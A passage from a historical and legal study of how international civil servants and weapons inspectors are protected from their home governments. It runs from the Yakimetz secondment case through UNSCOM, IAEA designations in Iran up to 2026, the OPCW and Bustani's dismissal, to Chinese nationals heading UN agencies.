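Vladimir Yakimetz, the Soviet defector whom Pérez de Cuéllar refused to keep, had been a government employee, which made his case harder. The International Court of Justice's *Application for Review of Judgment No. 333* (1987) sets out the facts. In 1977 the Soviet mission recommended him for a post in the Russian translation service. The United Nations offered him five years "on secondment from the USSR Government", but the letter of appointment he accepted did not mention secondment. When his contract was due to end in December 1982, the United Nations extended it for one year. This time the letter said he was on secondment, and he accepted it without comment.

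By then Yakimetz worked in programme planning. On 8 February 1983 the head of his office said he wanted to keep Yakimetz after the extra year. But there was evidence that the Soviet authorities had chosen a successor and wanted Yakimetz to train him. It was suggested that Yakimetz go to Moscow to do this, but the United Nations refused him leave for the trip. On 9 February he applied for asylum in the United States. The next day he resigned from all his Soviet government positions and assured the Secretary-General that he would carry out his UN contract.

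The United Nations put Yakimetz on special leave with full pay from 1 March, and on 11 March it barred him from its premises. In June it promoted him. The head of his office praised his work again in November and said he would recommend another extension. Two weeks later, on instructions from the Secretary-General's office, the administration told Yakimetz that his contract would end on 26 December. Nobody had consulted the head of his office, who called this "extraordinary".

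Yakimetz relied on a General Assembly resolution of December 1982, under which staff who had completed five years of good service on fixed-term contracts should receive "every reasonable consideration for a career appointment". In a letter of 21 December 1983, the head of personnel replied that Yakimetz was not in the same position as most staff, because his contract was based on secondment, and that he could expect no renewal "without the involvement of all the parties originally concerned". The head of personnel also refused to send his name to the board that considered appointments.

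UN officials then gave the press conflicting explanations. A spokesman said Yakimetz could apply for any post, including his old one, and would receive every consideration. But Emilio de Olivares, a senior aide to the Secretary-General, told The New York Times that an extension had needed Soviet consent and that "the Soviets refused". Yakimetz applied for a new UN job on 9 January 1984. He said he never received an acknowledgement, and the United Nations did not contradict him.

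### The tribunal divides over secondment

The UN tribunal rejected Yakimetz's claim on 8 June 1984. It found that he had been on secondment throughout, although the first letter did not mention it, and that his status could change only if he, the United Nations and the Soviet government all agreed. His resignation from Soviet service had therefore not created a new contract with the United Nations.

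The resolution obliged the Secretary-General to consider Yakimetz for a career appointment, but not to give him one. The tribunal inferred that he had done so from the letter of 21 December, which said he had given "careful consideration to the issues raised". It criticised him only for not saying so clearly and early enough.

Two members of the tribunal published individual opinions, which differed on secondment. Its president, Endre Ustor, voted with the majority but thought that secondment ruled out any further appointment, including a career post, unless the government consented. Arnold Kean, who dissented, thought that the government's view was only one factor to weigh. He pointed out that neither Yakimetz nor Moscow wanted him back in Soviet service. A Soviet veto would therefore only have stopped the United Nations from ever employing him, however much it needed him, and Kean could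 not believe that any Secretary-General would have agreed to one.

Kean's argument is hard to answer. Asking for a ministry's consent before keeping an employee is reasonable when the ministry expects the employee back. After February 1983 no ministry expected Yakimetz back, so requiring consent would only have let the Soviet government punish him for leaving.

### The International Court's narrow answer

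Staff could not appeal directly to the International Court of Justice, but a committee of member states could ask it to review a tribunal judgment on limited grounds. In Yakimetz's case, the committee asked whether the tribunal had failed to address a possible legal bar to employing him again, and whether it had made an error of law relating to the UN Charter. The Court replied on 27 May 1987.

The Court answered the first question unanimously. The tribunal had said that the Secretary-General had discretion over a career appointment, which would have made no sense if secondment ruled one out. The tribunal had therefore decided, by implication, that secondment was not an absolute bar. The Secretary-General had conceded this to the tribunal. An official who broke with his government could therefore still be considered for a permanent post, even if that government objected.

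The Court found no error on the second question, by eleven votes to three. Article 101 makes efficiency, competence and integrity the paramount consideration, but the Court noted that "paramount" does not mean "sole" and left the Secretary-General to balance these qualities against other factors. He had told the tribunal that he took account of Yakimetz's record and the events of February 1983. He had also considered "representations to diverse effect by the permanent missions of two member States".

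The last of these factors brought the case close to Rosescu. The UN tribunal had distinguished the two cases because nobody alleged that Secretary-General Pérez de Cuéllar had sought instructions from a government or put its wishes first. Yakimetz argued that Pérez de Cuéllar had never properly considered him because of a mistaken belief that Soviet consent was required, but did not accuse the Secretary-General of obeying Moscow. This argument let the Court avoid deciding how much weight a Secretary-General may give to a government's objection.

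The Court repeatedly said that its role was not to retry the case. It also declined to define secondment, although the United States and Italy wanted clarification. It accepted that the tribunal had not required the Secretary-General to show when or how he had considered Yakimetz, but it did not regard whether the tribunal should have done so as a question of Charter law.

### The case for Yakimetz

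The three dissenters, Judges Schwebel, Jennings and Evensen, thought that the Secretary-General had not given Yakimetz reasonable consideration. Schwebel (1987), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel*, argued that this was plain from the letter of 21 December, which gave secondment as the reason for not sending Yakimetz's name to the appointments board. In his view, a general phrase about considering "the issues" could not outweigh that specific refusal, and the Secretary-General had produced no other evidence.

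Schwebel also relied on Yakimetz's ban from the building. In 1985 the Secretary-General explained that Yakimetz was at the centre of a dispute between two member states and that his presence might have been disruptive. Schwebel doubted that anyone who thought Yakimetz too disruptive to eat in the cafeteria could be seriously considering him for a permanent job. He also doubted that Yakimetz had been seriously considered because his application of January 1984 was never answered.

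The tribunal's statute partly supported the majority's restraint because it limited the grounds of review. The committee had also refused to ask the Court whether the tribunal had made a fundamental procedural error, and the tribunal's reliance on an inference was most open to attack on that ground. Schwebel replied that the statute's drafters had wanted the Court to be the final authority on the Charter and on staff regulations based on it. He added that tribunals would be useless if they had to accept an executive's later, unproved account of what it had done.

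The dissenters were more convincing on the facts. The letter, the ban and Olivares's remark all suggest that the officials handling the case thought Soviet consent was necessary. The evidence against this was the letter's general phrase about careful consideration, the spokesman's remark that Yakimetz could apply for any post, and the Secretary-General's assertions after litigation began. Knox called the Court's opinion "poorly reasoned". He worked for the US State Department, which had criticised the tribunal's judgment in the case, but his criticism is fair, because the Court recognised a right to consideration but let the United Nations satisfy it by saying that it had considered the person.

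### Breaking with the home state

The tribunal had also suggested that Yakimetz's break with the Soviet Union raised doubts about whether he was suitable as an international civil servant. It took the idea from its judgment three weeks earlier in the case of Fischman, whom the Secretary-General had refused permission to seek permanent residence in the United States. In that case the tribunal had cited a "widely held belief" that officials should truly represent their country's culture, and that those who cut their ties with it no longer qualified for UN employment.

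This would have given home states great power over their nationals, because an official who fell out with the government could lose the standing to work for the United Nations, even without a secondment. The Secretary-General himself disagreed. He told the tribunal that a break with a government was no ground for ending anyone's contract, seconded or not, and that it was not for him to approve or disapprove of a change of allegiance.

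The Court found that the "widely held belief" was only what some delegates had said in a committee in 1953, and that the Assembly had never adopted it. It treated the passage as a side remark that had not affected the result. Judge Ago, who voted with the majority, went further in a separate opinion quoted by the United Nations survey, saying that the belief was incompatible with Article 100 and "with the very concept of an international civil service".

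Schwebel thought the tribunal's remark was an error of Charter law, since Article 101 does not mention nationality. He also argued that an official might change nationality to avoid taking instructions from home. This is plausible for Yakimetz, whose government had wanted him to train his own replacement. Not everyone who emigrates has this motive, but because some may, a break with the home state is poor evidence of unfitness for international service.

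### Qiu, Zhou and Yao

The tribunal returned to these questions when three Chinese interpreters, Rong Qiu, Kefu Zhou and Jiping Yao, brought a case in February 1990. According to Knox, the United Nations had offered them five-year contracts in September 1984, just after they finished its training course at the Beijing Institute of Foreign Languages. Their letters of appointment said they were "on secondment from the Government of China". They received very good ratings, and in the spring of 1989 their department recommended them for probationary appointments that could lead to a career.

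After the Chinese government violently suppressed the Beijing protests in June 1989, political differences divided the Chinese staff. The government wanted three interpreters back, and the United Nations did not keep them. The UN argued that Chinese delegates, the main users of the interpretation service, had to trust interpreters to convey their statements objectively, and that the service could not run efficiently when colleagues were openly hostile to each other over politics. It also feared that ending the regular rotation of staff back to China would endanger the Beijing training course, then its only source of Chinese language staff.

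The first two arguments have some force, because an interpreter whom delegates distrust is of limited use. But accepting them would also have let a government create a reason for removing someone by declaring that it had lost confidence in them. An organisation could deal with real doubts by checking the quality of the interpretation, and these interpreters had very good ratings.

The concern about the Beijing course arose because the UN depended on one supplier, and it had a similar problem with Russian. *The Many Ways the U.N. Serves the USSR* (Geran, 1984) cites the law professor Theodor Meron on an apparent understanding that the UN would recruit Russian interpreters and translators only from the Soviet Union. Geran was writing for the Heritage Foundation, which was hostile to the Soviet role at the UN, but the arrangement would help explain why Moscow had so much influence over language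 posts. A government that controls the supply of recruits can put pressure on an organisation even if it has no legal right to recall its staff.

The UN Administrative Tribunal's *Judgement No. 482* records that the three interpreters asked for reinstatement and argued that the United Nations should have kept them after 31 January 1990. The tribunal ruled for them on 25 May, less than three months after they filed the case. It quoted the principle from *Levcik* that the Secretary-General cannot use a government's decision to justify his own unless there is a secondment. The three later received career appointments.

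The words "on secondment" in a letter of appointment were therefore not enough to establish a secondment. Secondment, as defined in Higgins, requires a government job that the person leaves and has a right to return to, agreed terms, and a fixed period. Yakimetz had resigned from a post at the Soviet Foreign Ministry. The interpreters had come straight from a training course, so they had no government job to be seconded from.

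If a secondment is genuine, the organisation cannot extend it without the home state's consent. But if the state refuses, the organisation may still give the official a new appointment of its own. If there was no genuine secondment, the government's wishes do not justify ending the person's service. This division is sensible because it protects a ministry's claim to its own staff without giving the government control over all its nationals. It does less for officials on genuine secondment, because they must still persuade an executive head to appoint them against their government's wishes, and the head can easily decline, as Yakimetz shows.

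### Officials held in their own countries

A tribunal could help only staff who were free to bring a case. In 1979 the Polish authorities arrested Alicja Wesolowska, a UN employee, during a visit to Warsaw. A military court sentenced her in 1980 to seven years in prison for espionage. In December 1985 Romania recalled Liviu Bota, the director of the UN's disarmament research institute in Geneva, and did not let him return to his post.

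UN officials are immune only for official acts, so a government can allege that an official's conduct fell outside them, as the United States did with Gubitchev. If the trial is open, the United Nations can examine that claim. When a state holds someone in secret, the organisation may not learn what the person is supposed to have done.

The International Court recognised in 1949 that the United Nations could bring an international claim for injuries to its staff, but the right to claim after an injury did not get anyone out of prison. In the 1949 case, Gerald Fitzmaurice argued for Britain that an official could not be loyal to the organisation against his own state and still depend on that state for protection, an argument Schwebel quoted in 1987.

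During the late 1980s the United Nations concentrated on getting access to detained staff. Its survey records a proposal that states should let a UN security official see an arrested staff member within 24 hours and formally explain the arrest within 48. Staff representatives also wanted independent doctors to visit prisoners. In 1987 the heads of the UN agencies agreed that if a state clearly violated immunity and the employer could not resolve the case, the Secretary-General would ask them to suspend all but purely humanitarian operations in that country until it was settled. Suspension could put pressure on a state that valued its UN programmes, but it would also harm people who had nothing to do with the arrest.

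A home state could sometimes lawfully interrupt an official's service. In 1987 the UN's lawyers considered whether a country that hosted a regional UN office could conscript one of its nationals on the staff. The general convention on immunities exempts officials from national service, but the agreement with the host country made an exception for its own nationals. The lawyers concluded, with some doubt, that there was no legal ground for opposing the call-up. Unless the official resigned, he would leave under the terms of his contract or, if it had no special provision, take unpaid leave until his national service or his contract ended.

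Dumitru Mazilu's case tested the protection of people who work for the United Nations without being on its staff. Mazilu, a Romanian, belonged to an expert body on discrimination and minorities, which in 1985 asked him to write a report on human rights and youth. Romania then stopped him from travelling to present it, saying he was ill. The United Nations asked the International Court whether the convention's protection for "experts on missions" applied to him.

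On 15 December 1989 the Court unanimously decided that Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian expert preparing a report for a UN sub-commission, was entitled to immunity. Experts on UN assignments had the immunities they needed to work independently, whether or not they had to travel, and could rely on them against their own states unless those states had made a valid reservation. Mazilu's immunity continued while he worked on the report, even though his term on the sub-commission had ended. The Court was not asked whether Romania had violated his immunity. By the time of the opinion, Mazilu had managed to send a report out of the country and the United Nations had circulated it. The Romanian government fell a week later, so it is not known whether it would have complied.

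The opinion established that a home state could not treat such an expert as merely one of its citizens. But the state still controlled his passport, as it would that of any official who went home on leave or, like Meng Hongwei of Interpol in 2018, on a visit.

### Secondment after 1990

The judgment for the Chinese interpreters made the UN's usual paperwork look inadequate. In 1990 the Secretary-General reported to the Assembly's budget committee on secondment. Drawing on that report, Knox explains that the UN normally recorded a government secondment with only a note on the letter of appointment, and used detailed agreements only when it lent its own staff to other organisations. The Soviet Union was also beginning to accept career appointments for its nationals.

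In November 1994 the tribunal again examined whether a secondment was valid, in a case brought by an official named Rebizov. The headnote in the United Nations yearbook refers to a right "to be evaluated solely on objective grounds" for an extension. This was better protection than Yakimetz had received, because it covered the grounds for a decision as well as whether anyone had considered the official.

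In 1995 the Assembly abolished the review procedure that had brought Yakimetz's case before the International Court, and in 2009 it replaced the old tribunal with a Dispute Tribunal and an Appeals Tribunal. The staff rules still allow fixed-term appointments for people on loan from governments. Several recent rulings on secondment concern loans between UN bodies, which are easier to enforce because both employers belong to the same legal system.

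The children's agency UNICEF told an employee on secondment that he could return only if he won a competition for a vacant post. In *UNDT/2015/002, Tran Nguyen* (2015), the UN Dispute Tribunal held that this violated the terms of his secondment, under which he kept his employment rights at UNICEF. In *Varona v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2021), it found that UN Women had acted unlawfully by not renewing an employee's contract after her secondment to another agency. In June 2025, the tribunal's *Judgment No. UNDT/2025/041* overturned a refusal to grant a continuing appointment, the present form of open-ended contract, to a planning officer whose service included a secondment from UNICEF.

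These rulings protect an employee's right to return to the organisation that lent them. The tribunals cannot enforce that right against a foreign ministry, so an official on loan from a government can win a case against the United Nations and still have no job at home.

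## Weapons inspectors from rival states, 1991–2026

Weapons inspectors come across secrets in the ordinary course of their work, unlike Soviet intelligence officers at the United Nations, who mostly used their posts as cover and looked for secrets elsewhere. Inspectors walk through missile plants, read purchasing files and learn which guards protect which buildings, and their home states may want this information. The inspected state therefore fears leaks, while other governments fear that a biased inspector will find too much or too little. If the inspected state can turn inspectors away, it can use the fear of leaks as an excuse to remove those who know most.

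### Experts on loan to UNSCOM

In April 1991, after the war over Kuwait, the Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear programme. UNSCOM needed people who could recognise a nerve-agent plant or a missile part. Most of them worked for governments, which lent them to UNSCOM, often for a single mission, and usually kept paying them.

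Borrowing staff from governments gave UNSCOM scarce skills quickly and cheaply, but did nothing to prevent leaks or bias. In 1961 Hammarskjöld had worried about officials who depended on their government for their next job, and many of UNSCOM's inspectors depended on their government for their current salary as well.

UNSCOM also relied on governments for information, and more than 40 countries were helping it by January 1999, according to RFE/RL (1999). Iraq's concealment gave it good reason to accept this help. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who ran UNSCOM from 1997 to 1999, told Middle East Quarterly that it had worked with intelligence agencies from several countries because it faced "a massive wall of deceit". He called these relationships "absolutely legal", since the Security Council had asked all states to give every possible assistance.

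### The listening operation

To learn how Iraq was hiding its weapons, UNSCOM began eavesdropping on the security units that guarded them. Time reported that Scott Ritter, a leading inspector and former American marine, persuaded Israel's intelligence agency to supply scanners for the units' radio and mobile phone frequencies. Inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq in backpacks. By the end of 1997, Butler and his colleagues feared that an Iraqi search would expose the inspectors carrying them. The operation was also producing a huge amount of material.

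Ritter and Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM before Butler, said the United Nations controlled this early operation. In an article reprinted by Global Policy Forum, Ritter said his team would "dump" anything it learned about Saddam Hussein's personal safety. He said this arrangement ended in March 1998, when Washington pressed British and Israeli intelligence to stop supporting the operation and took it over. According to the article, Butler approved.

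The American government confirmed part of this account. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, it acknowledged installing equipment in Iraq to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. The Arms Control Association also cites a Washington Post report that the United States gave Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, the parts of the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept other material. If the report is right, one member state obtained intelligence through a UN inspection that the UN never saw.

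American officials replied that Iraq was to blame, because the same institutions guarded both its weapons and its ruler. This explains why the intercepts contained information about the regime, but does not justify keeping it. Ritter said his team had faced the same problem and thrown such material away. Another article on the Global Policy Forum website pointed out that the State Department's denial in January 1999 did not rule out American use of such material. An operation meant to find banned weapons could still have produced information that Washington wanted for itself.

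In March 1999, The Washington Post described a separate American operation, which it said had run without UNSCOM's knowledge and was unrelated to its mandate. The White House and the State Department refused to comment directly. Butler, Ekeus and Secretary-General Kofi Annan all denied knowing of it. The evidence for this operation is weaker than for the one Washington confirmed, but it would have been a more serious abuse, because UNSCOM's leaders could not have limited something they did not know about.

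An article on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (1999) noted that press accounts differed, with The New York Times describing one CIA spy who set up an automated listening device and Time describing several military intelligence operatives who planted bugs. The same article alleged that France and Russia had also used inspectors as spies. If so, hiring from many countries gave more governments a source inside UNSCOM rather than making them check one another.

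"Have we facilitated spying? Are we spies? Absolutely not!" Butler said when the reports appeared. He may well have cared only about weapons. But once he let one government run the equipment and choose what to pass on, his intentions could not guarantee how that government would use what it kept.

UNSCOM had already stopped work in Iraq after American and British air strikes in December 1998. According to Crossette's *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (1999), the spying reports made UNSCOM's return much less likely, and some officials feared that they would damage other UN disarmament work. The reports also gave Iraq, which had obstructed inspectors for years, a respectable reason for doing so.

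### UNMOVIC and Article 100

On 17 December 1999 the Security Council voted eleven to none, with four abstentions, to replace UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), according to the United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq* (1999). Under the Council's *UN Resolution 1284*, UNMOVIC's staff were to be "international civil servants subject to Article 100" and come from as many countries as possible.

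The United Nations now employed the inspectors and paid them out of Iraq's oil revenue. Hans Blix, a Swede who had run the IAEA, headed UNMOVIC. He accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them private access to the inspectors' findings in return.

These rules reduced the danger of leaks by ending home-state pay and the exchange of intelligence. They did less to address inspectors' concerns about their future careers, because UNMOVIC was temporary and some inspectors would return to government laboratories. The rules also reduced the inspectors' expertise, and some former UNSCOM inspectors complained that their successors lacked experience of Iraq and its methods of concealment.

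Despite the new staff rules, Iraq kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years. It agreed to admit the inspectors in the autumn of 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. Inspections began on 27 November and ended in March 2003, when the United Nations withdrew its staff just before the invasion.

Saddam Hussein accused the new inspectors of intelligence work in January 2003, but no scandal like UNSCOM's followed. The lack of a scandal is only modest evidence against leaks, since a successful spy leaves little trace and the inspections lasted less than four months.

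There is better evidence that UNMOVIC's findings were impartial. In January 2003 Blix told the Security Council that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. In February he questioned American evidence about a munitions site. UNMOVIC found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and neither did the American-led investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion. But its findings did not persuade Washington or London to delay the invasion. Article 100 could help inspectors report honestly, but it gave governments no reason to act on reports they disliked.

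### Designated inspectors at the IAEA

The IAEA, founded in 1957, employs its own inspectors, although the Soviet officials on its staff during the Cold War were on loan from Moscow. Its statute forbids staff to take instructions from governments or reveal confidential information. The agency designates inspectors by proposing them for work in a given state, which may refuse them. An early IAEA paper explains that designation concerns an inspector's assignment to particular tasks and is separate from recruitment. A state can therefore keep an inspector out of its plants without ending that person's employment.

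The agency's standard safeguards agreement, which lets it check that a state is not diverting nuclear material to weapons, sets out the procedure:

1. The Director General, the agency's executive head, sends the state the inspector's name, qualifications, nationality and grade.
2. The state has 30 days to accept or refuse.
3. If it refuses, or later objects to someone it had accepted, the agency must propose somebody else.
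4. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board of Governors, on which 35 states sit.

The founders of the United Nations rejected a government veto over appointments in 1945. The IAEA's procedure is narrower, since it lets a state veto inspectors only for work in that state. This reduces the danger of leaks, because a state need not show its enrichment plants to a national of its main enemy. It also risks excluding expertise, because the agreement does not require a state to give a reason, so it can refuse an inspector for being highly skilled.

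### Iran's refusals

Iran has used this right repeatedly. In 2007 it barred 38 inspectors, apparently in retaliation for UN sanctions, the Associated Press (2010) reported. In 2010 it banned two more, claiming they had misreported what they saw. Yukiya Amano, then Director General, said he had full confidence in their professionalism and impartiality. He said Iran's repeated objections to inspectors who knew its nuclear facilities were hampering the agency's work.

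The most damaging refusals came in September 2023, when, according to the IAEA (2023), Iran removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors in the country. Shine and Shavit (2023), in *Iran vs. the IAEA and the West*, put the number at eight, including experts in enrichment technology. Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, conceded that the agreement formally permitted this but said that it directly and severely affected inspections.

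According to a diplomat in Vienna cited by Dawn (2023), Iran had removed all the French and German inspectors, and there were already no Americans or Britons. France, Germany and Britain had just announced that they would keep sanctions on Iranian missiles and drones. The timing suggests retaliation against governments, but Iran defended the decision as a response to political conduct. Davenport (2023) reports in *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate* that the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation accused the inspectors of having political agendas.

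Iran may have wanted to punish the Europeans, remove experts or both, but the effect on inspections was much the same. Few countries enrich uranium, so a state that bars inspectors from several of them also bars much of the available expertise. The agency can replace a French enrichment specialist with someone from a country Iran trusts, but the replacement may need years to learn what the specialist knew.

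The Board has had little success in getting such decisions reversed. It can report a state to the Security Council but cannot make it issue a visa. In June 2024 the Board called on Iran to restore the designations (IAEA 2024).

A smaller dispute arose in 2025 over documents. After an inspection of the underground enrichment plant at Fordow on 14 May, two inspectors took pages describing its interior back to Vienna instead of leaving them in the agency's office at the plant. The agency returned the pages on 26 May and expressed regret. In August Iran called this a breach of the safeguards agreement and objected to the two inspectors remaining designated for Iran. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) calls the objection unjustified, because removing the pages had not compromised security and nobody had breached confidentiality.

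The agency's explanation is plausible, but the inspectors had broken a simple rule about where documents had to be kept. In 2025, Iranian politicians and media also accused the agency of passing secrets to Israel, though no public evidence shows that an inspector did so. Still, after UNSCOM, a government could reasonably ask who might receive a description of an underground plant, particularly when Israel attacked that plant within weeks.

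### Iran in late 2026

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September the IAEA and Iran agreed on procedures for restarting inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November. American and Israeli forces attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The IAEA's June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, gives this chronology.

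In September 2025, Iran still had 122 designated inspectors it was willing to accept, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). But accepting an inspector did not, in practice, oblige it to open a particular site.

In September 2026 Iran's ambassador to the IAEA explained why Iran would not let inspectors visit the bombed sites. Najafi (2026) argued in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that nobody could visit them safely while the threat of attack continued, and pointed out that the agency had withdrawn its own inspectors for the same reason. He also accused the agency's Secretariat of "politically influenced reporting", a broader charge than Iran's earlier complaints about particular inspectors.

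His safety argument has some force for damaged plants in a country that might be bombed again, but it is weaker for undamaged ones. The June report lists ten declared facilities, besides the Bushehr power station, that were unaffected by the 2025 attacks. The agency visited none of the ten in the months before the report. It did inspect Bushehr, even though Iran had reported several attacks there in March and April.

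The Board voted 23 to 3 on 9 September to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger against. Russia and China can veto any action by the Council, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judged a response unlikely. The designation procedure relies on the Board to deal with a state that obstructs inspections, but the Board's strongest measure, reporting the state to the Council, now depends on governments that disagree about Iran.

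By November the agency could not say where Iran's enriched uranium was. It estimated that the stockpile had included 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, when the first attacks began in June 2025. It also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the day before those attacks, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

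Iran told the agency that month that talks on monitoring could not proceed under American threats. It also complained about an American reward of up to 20 million dollars for information on its nuclear programme (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). Iran had a fair point about the reward, because inspectors are among the few foreigners who might have such information, and the offer could lead people to suspect even an honest inspector of selling it.

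On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter. Changing the inspectors' nationalities or contracts would do little to settle this dispute, because Iran fears that its enemies will bomb what inspectors find, and even an inspector who never leaks must report to a Board on which those enemies may sit.

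### Secrecy and short service at the OPCW

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has enforced the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. Its inspectors visit private chemical factories as well as military sites, so a leak could help a commercial competitor or a foreign army. A state may refuse a proposed inspector, as at the IAEA.

The convention has an annex on confidentiality. Staff may see only the information their jobs require, and they sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave. A state receives at least 30 days' notice before an employee gets clearance to see confidential information about activities on its territory. The Director-General can discipline someone who breaks the rules and, in a serious case, waive the person's immunity so that a court can act.

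Narrow access limits what any one employee can leak, but it may also stop an analyst from noticing that two states' files describe parts of the same purchase. The penalties should deter an inspector from selling a formula to a company, but they are less useful against one who gives it to his own government, because that government does not want him punished and may be the only one able to arrest him.

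The OPCW also limits most staff to seven years of service. This keeps posts open to new people, including nationals of states that joined late, and stops any government from keeping the same trusted national in a post for decades. The limit could therefore reduce long-term bias, but it is a doubtful protection against leaks because turnover increases the number of people who have seen confidential files.

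Because of the tenure limit, an inspector who has learned how old munitions leak, or how a particular state keeps its records, must leave just when that knowledge is most useful. The limit also makes officials think about their next employer, which for a chemical weapons specialist may well be the home state's defence ministry. The League's majority in 1930 and the Preparatory Commission in 1945 had both favoured long careers to avoid this kind of dependence on a future employer.

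### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the OPCW's first Director-General. Its member states had reappointed him for a second four-year term, due to end in May 2005. In 2002 the United States accused him of mismanagement and tried to have him removed. Bustani believed this was because he was trying to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have opened it to OPCW inspections.

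The United States first tried to remove José Bustani, the OPCW's director-general, through the Executive Council, but did not win enough support. It then took the matter to a special session of the Conference of the States Parties, where every member has a vote. In April 2002 the Conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

Bustani took his case to the ILO's administrative tribunal, which also hears complaints from OPCW staff. According to Migalhas, a Brazilian legal news site, he argued that "lack of confidence" was too vague and subjective to justify dismissal, and that the Conference had bowed to political pressure. The OPCW replied that the tribunal had no power to review a political decision by the organization's member states.

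The ILO Administrative Tribunal ruled for Bustani in July 2003. In *Judgment No. 2232*, it reasoned that a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head. If member states could end that term whenever they liked, the head would be exposed to political pressure and changes of government. The tribunal set aside Bustani's dismissal and awarded him his pay for the rest of his term, minus his other earnings, plus 50,000 euros for the injury to him.

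Member states had a serious argument that they need some way to remove a Director-General who has failed, because the role involves political judgments and depends on governments' cooperation. The legal commentary *Casenote* notes that the head of an organisation has a dual position, and that being its employee is only one part of it. The tribunal's reasoning would still let states remove a head for good cause after a fair procedure. It ruled out dismissal at their unrestricted discretion, which would have let a powerful member threaten the head over any inspection it disliked.

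The judgment did not put Bustani back in office. The OPCW had appointed Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina to succeed him a year earlier, so the states that wanted a different Director-General already had one. The organisation as a whole paid the compensation.

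## Chinese nationals at the head of United Nations agencies, 2007–2026

The Bustani case was about how governments could remove the head of an international organisation. Since the late 2000s, American and European governments have worried more about how these heads win their posts, because several have been Chinese nationals. Most of these posts are in the UN's specialised agencies, such as the WHO and the FAO, which have their own member states, budgets and executive heads.

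Member states usually choose an agency's head from candidates nominated by governments. A candidate's home state therefore campaigns for them, and if they win, they must promise to take no instructions from it.

### From four agencies to one

Margaret Chan, a doctor from Hong Kong, became the first Chinese national to head a specialised agency when she took over the WHO in 2007. *How the U.S. Should Address Rising Chinese Influence at the United Nations* (Schaefer, 2019), a Heritage Foundation paper, lists those who followed. Li Yong took charge of the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) in 2013. In 2015 Zhao Houlin became head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which sets technical standards for telephone and data networks, and Fang Liu became head of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which does the same for air travel.

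Chinese nationals therefore headed four of the 15 agencies in 2015 and 2016. The number fell to three when Chan left in July 2017 and returned to four in 2019, when Qu Dongyu, China's deputy agriculture minister, was elected to head the FAO. Schaefer points out that Chinese nationals had already headed four agencies before President Trump took office, although many commentators blamed his retreat from the UN. In 2019 French nationals headed two agencies, and British and American nationals headed one each.

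Qu received 108 votes, against 71 for Catherine Geslain-Lanéelle of France and 12 for Davit Kirvalidze of Georgia, whom the United States had backed, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Chinese biologist Qu Dongyu to focus on hunger, poverty eradication* (2019). Western governments had failed to agree on a candidate, but Qu would have won even if all of Kirvalidze's votes had gone to Geslain-Lanéelle.

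Critics accused China of buying and forcing votes for Qu Dongyu. *China already leads 4 of the 15 U.N. specialized agencies* (Lam and Fung, 2020) reports that China forgave Cameroon's debt a month before Cameroon's candidate withdrew. It also cites American officials who said that China had threatened to cut off trade with Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay. *Inside China's Strategy to Reshape the United Nations*, by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, repeats an allegation that China pressed delegates from developing countries to photograph their ballots. This would have been a serious abuse, because the ballot was supposed to be secret. But much of the evidence comes from the United States, which backed a rival candidate, and it concerns how Beijing campaigned, not how Qu behaved in office.

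In March 2020, China sought to lead a fifth agency, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), which runs international systems for registering patents and trademarks. China's candidate, Wang Binying, had joined WIPO in 1992 and had been a deputy head since 2009. The United States and the European Union objected to China's weak protection of intellectual property. According to Lam and Fung, the United States reportedly campaigned for its preferred candidate, while China reportedly offered investment and jobs in return for votes. Daren Tang of Singapore won the post.

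Wang had the kind of long international career that the Preparatory Commission had recommended in 1945 as a protection against national influence, but other governments still did not see her as independent of China. Beijing had nominated her and was campaigning for her, which gave them some reason for doubt. However, their main complaint was about Chinese policy rather than anything she had done at WIPO.

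China lost its other posts as terms ended. Li Yong and Fang Liu left in 2021, and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, succeeded Zhao at the start of 2023. In April 2026, Qu still headed the FAO and Li Junhua, a former Chinese ambassador, headed the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs, according to *People's Republic of China (PRC) Representation in International Organizations* (2026), a memo by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The department is part of the Secretariat, so its head answers to the Secretary-General.

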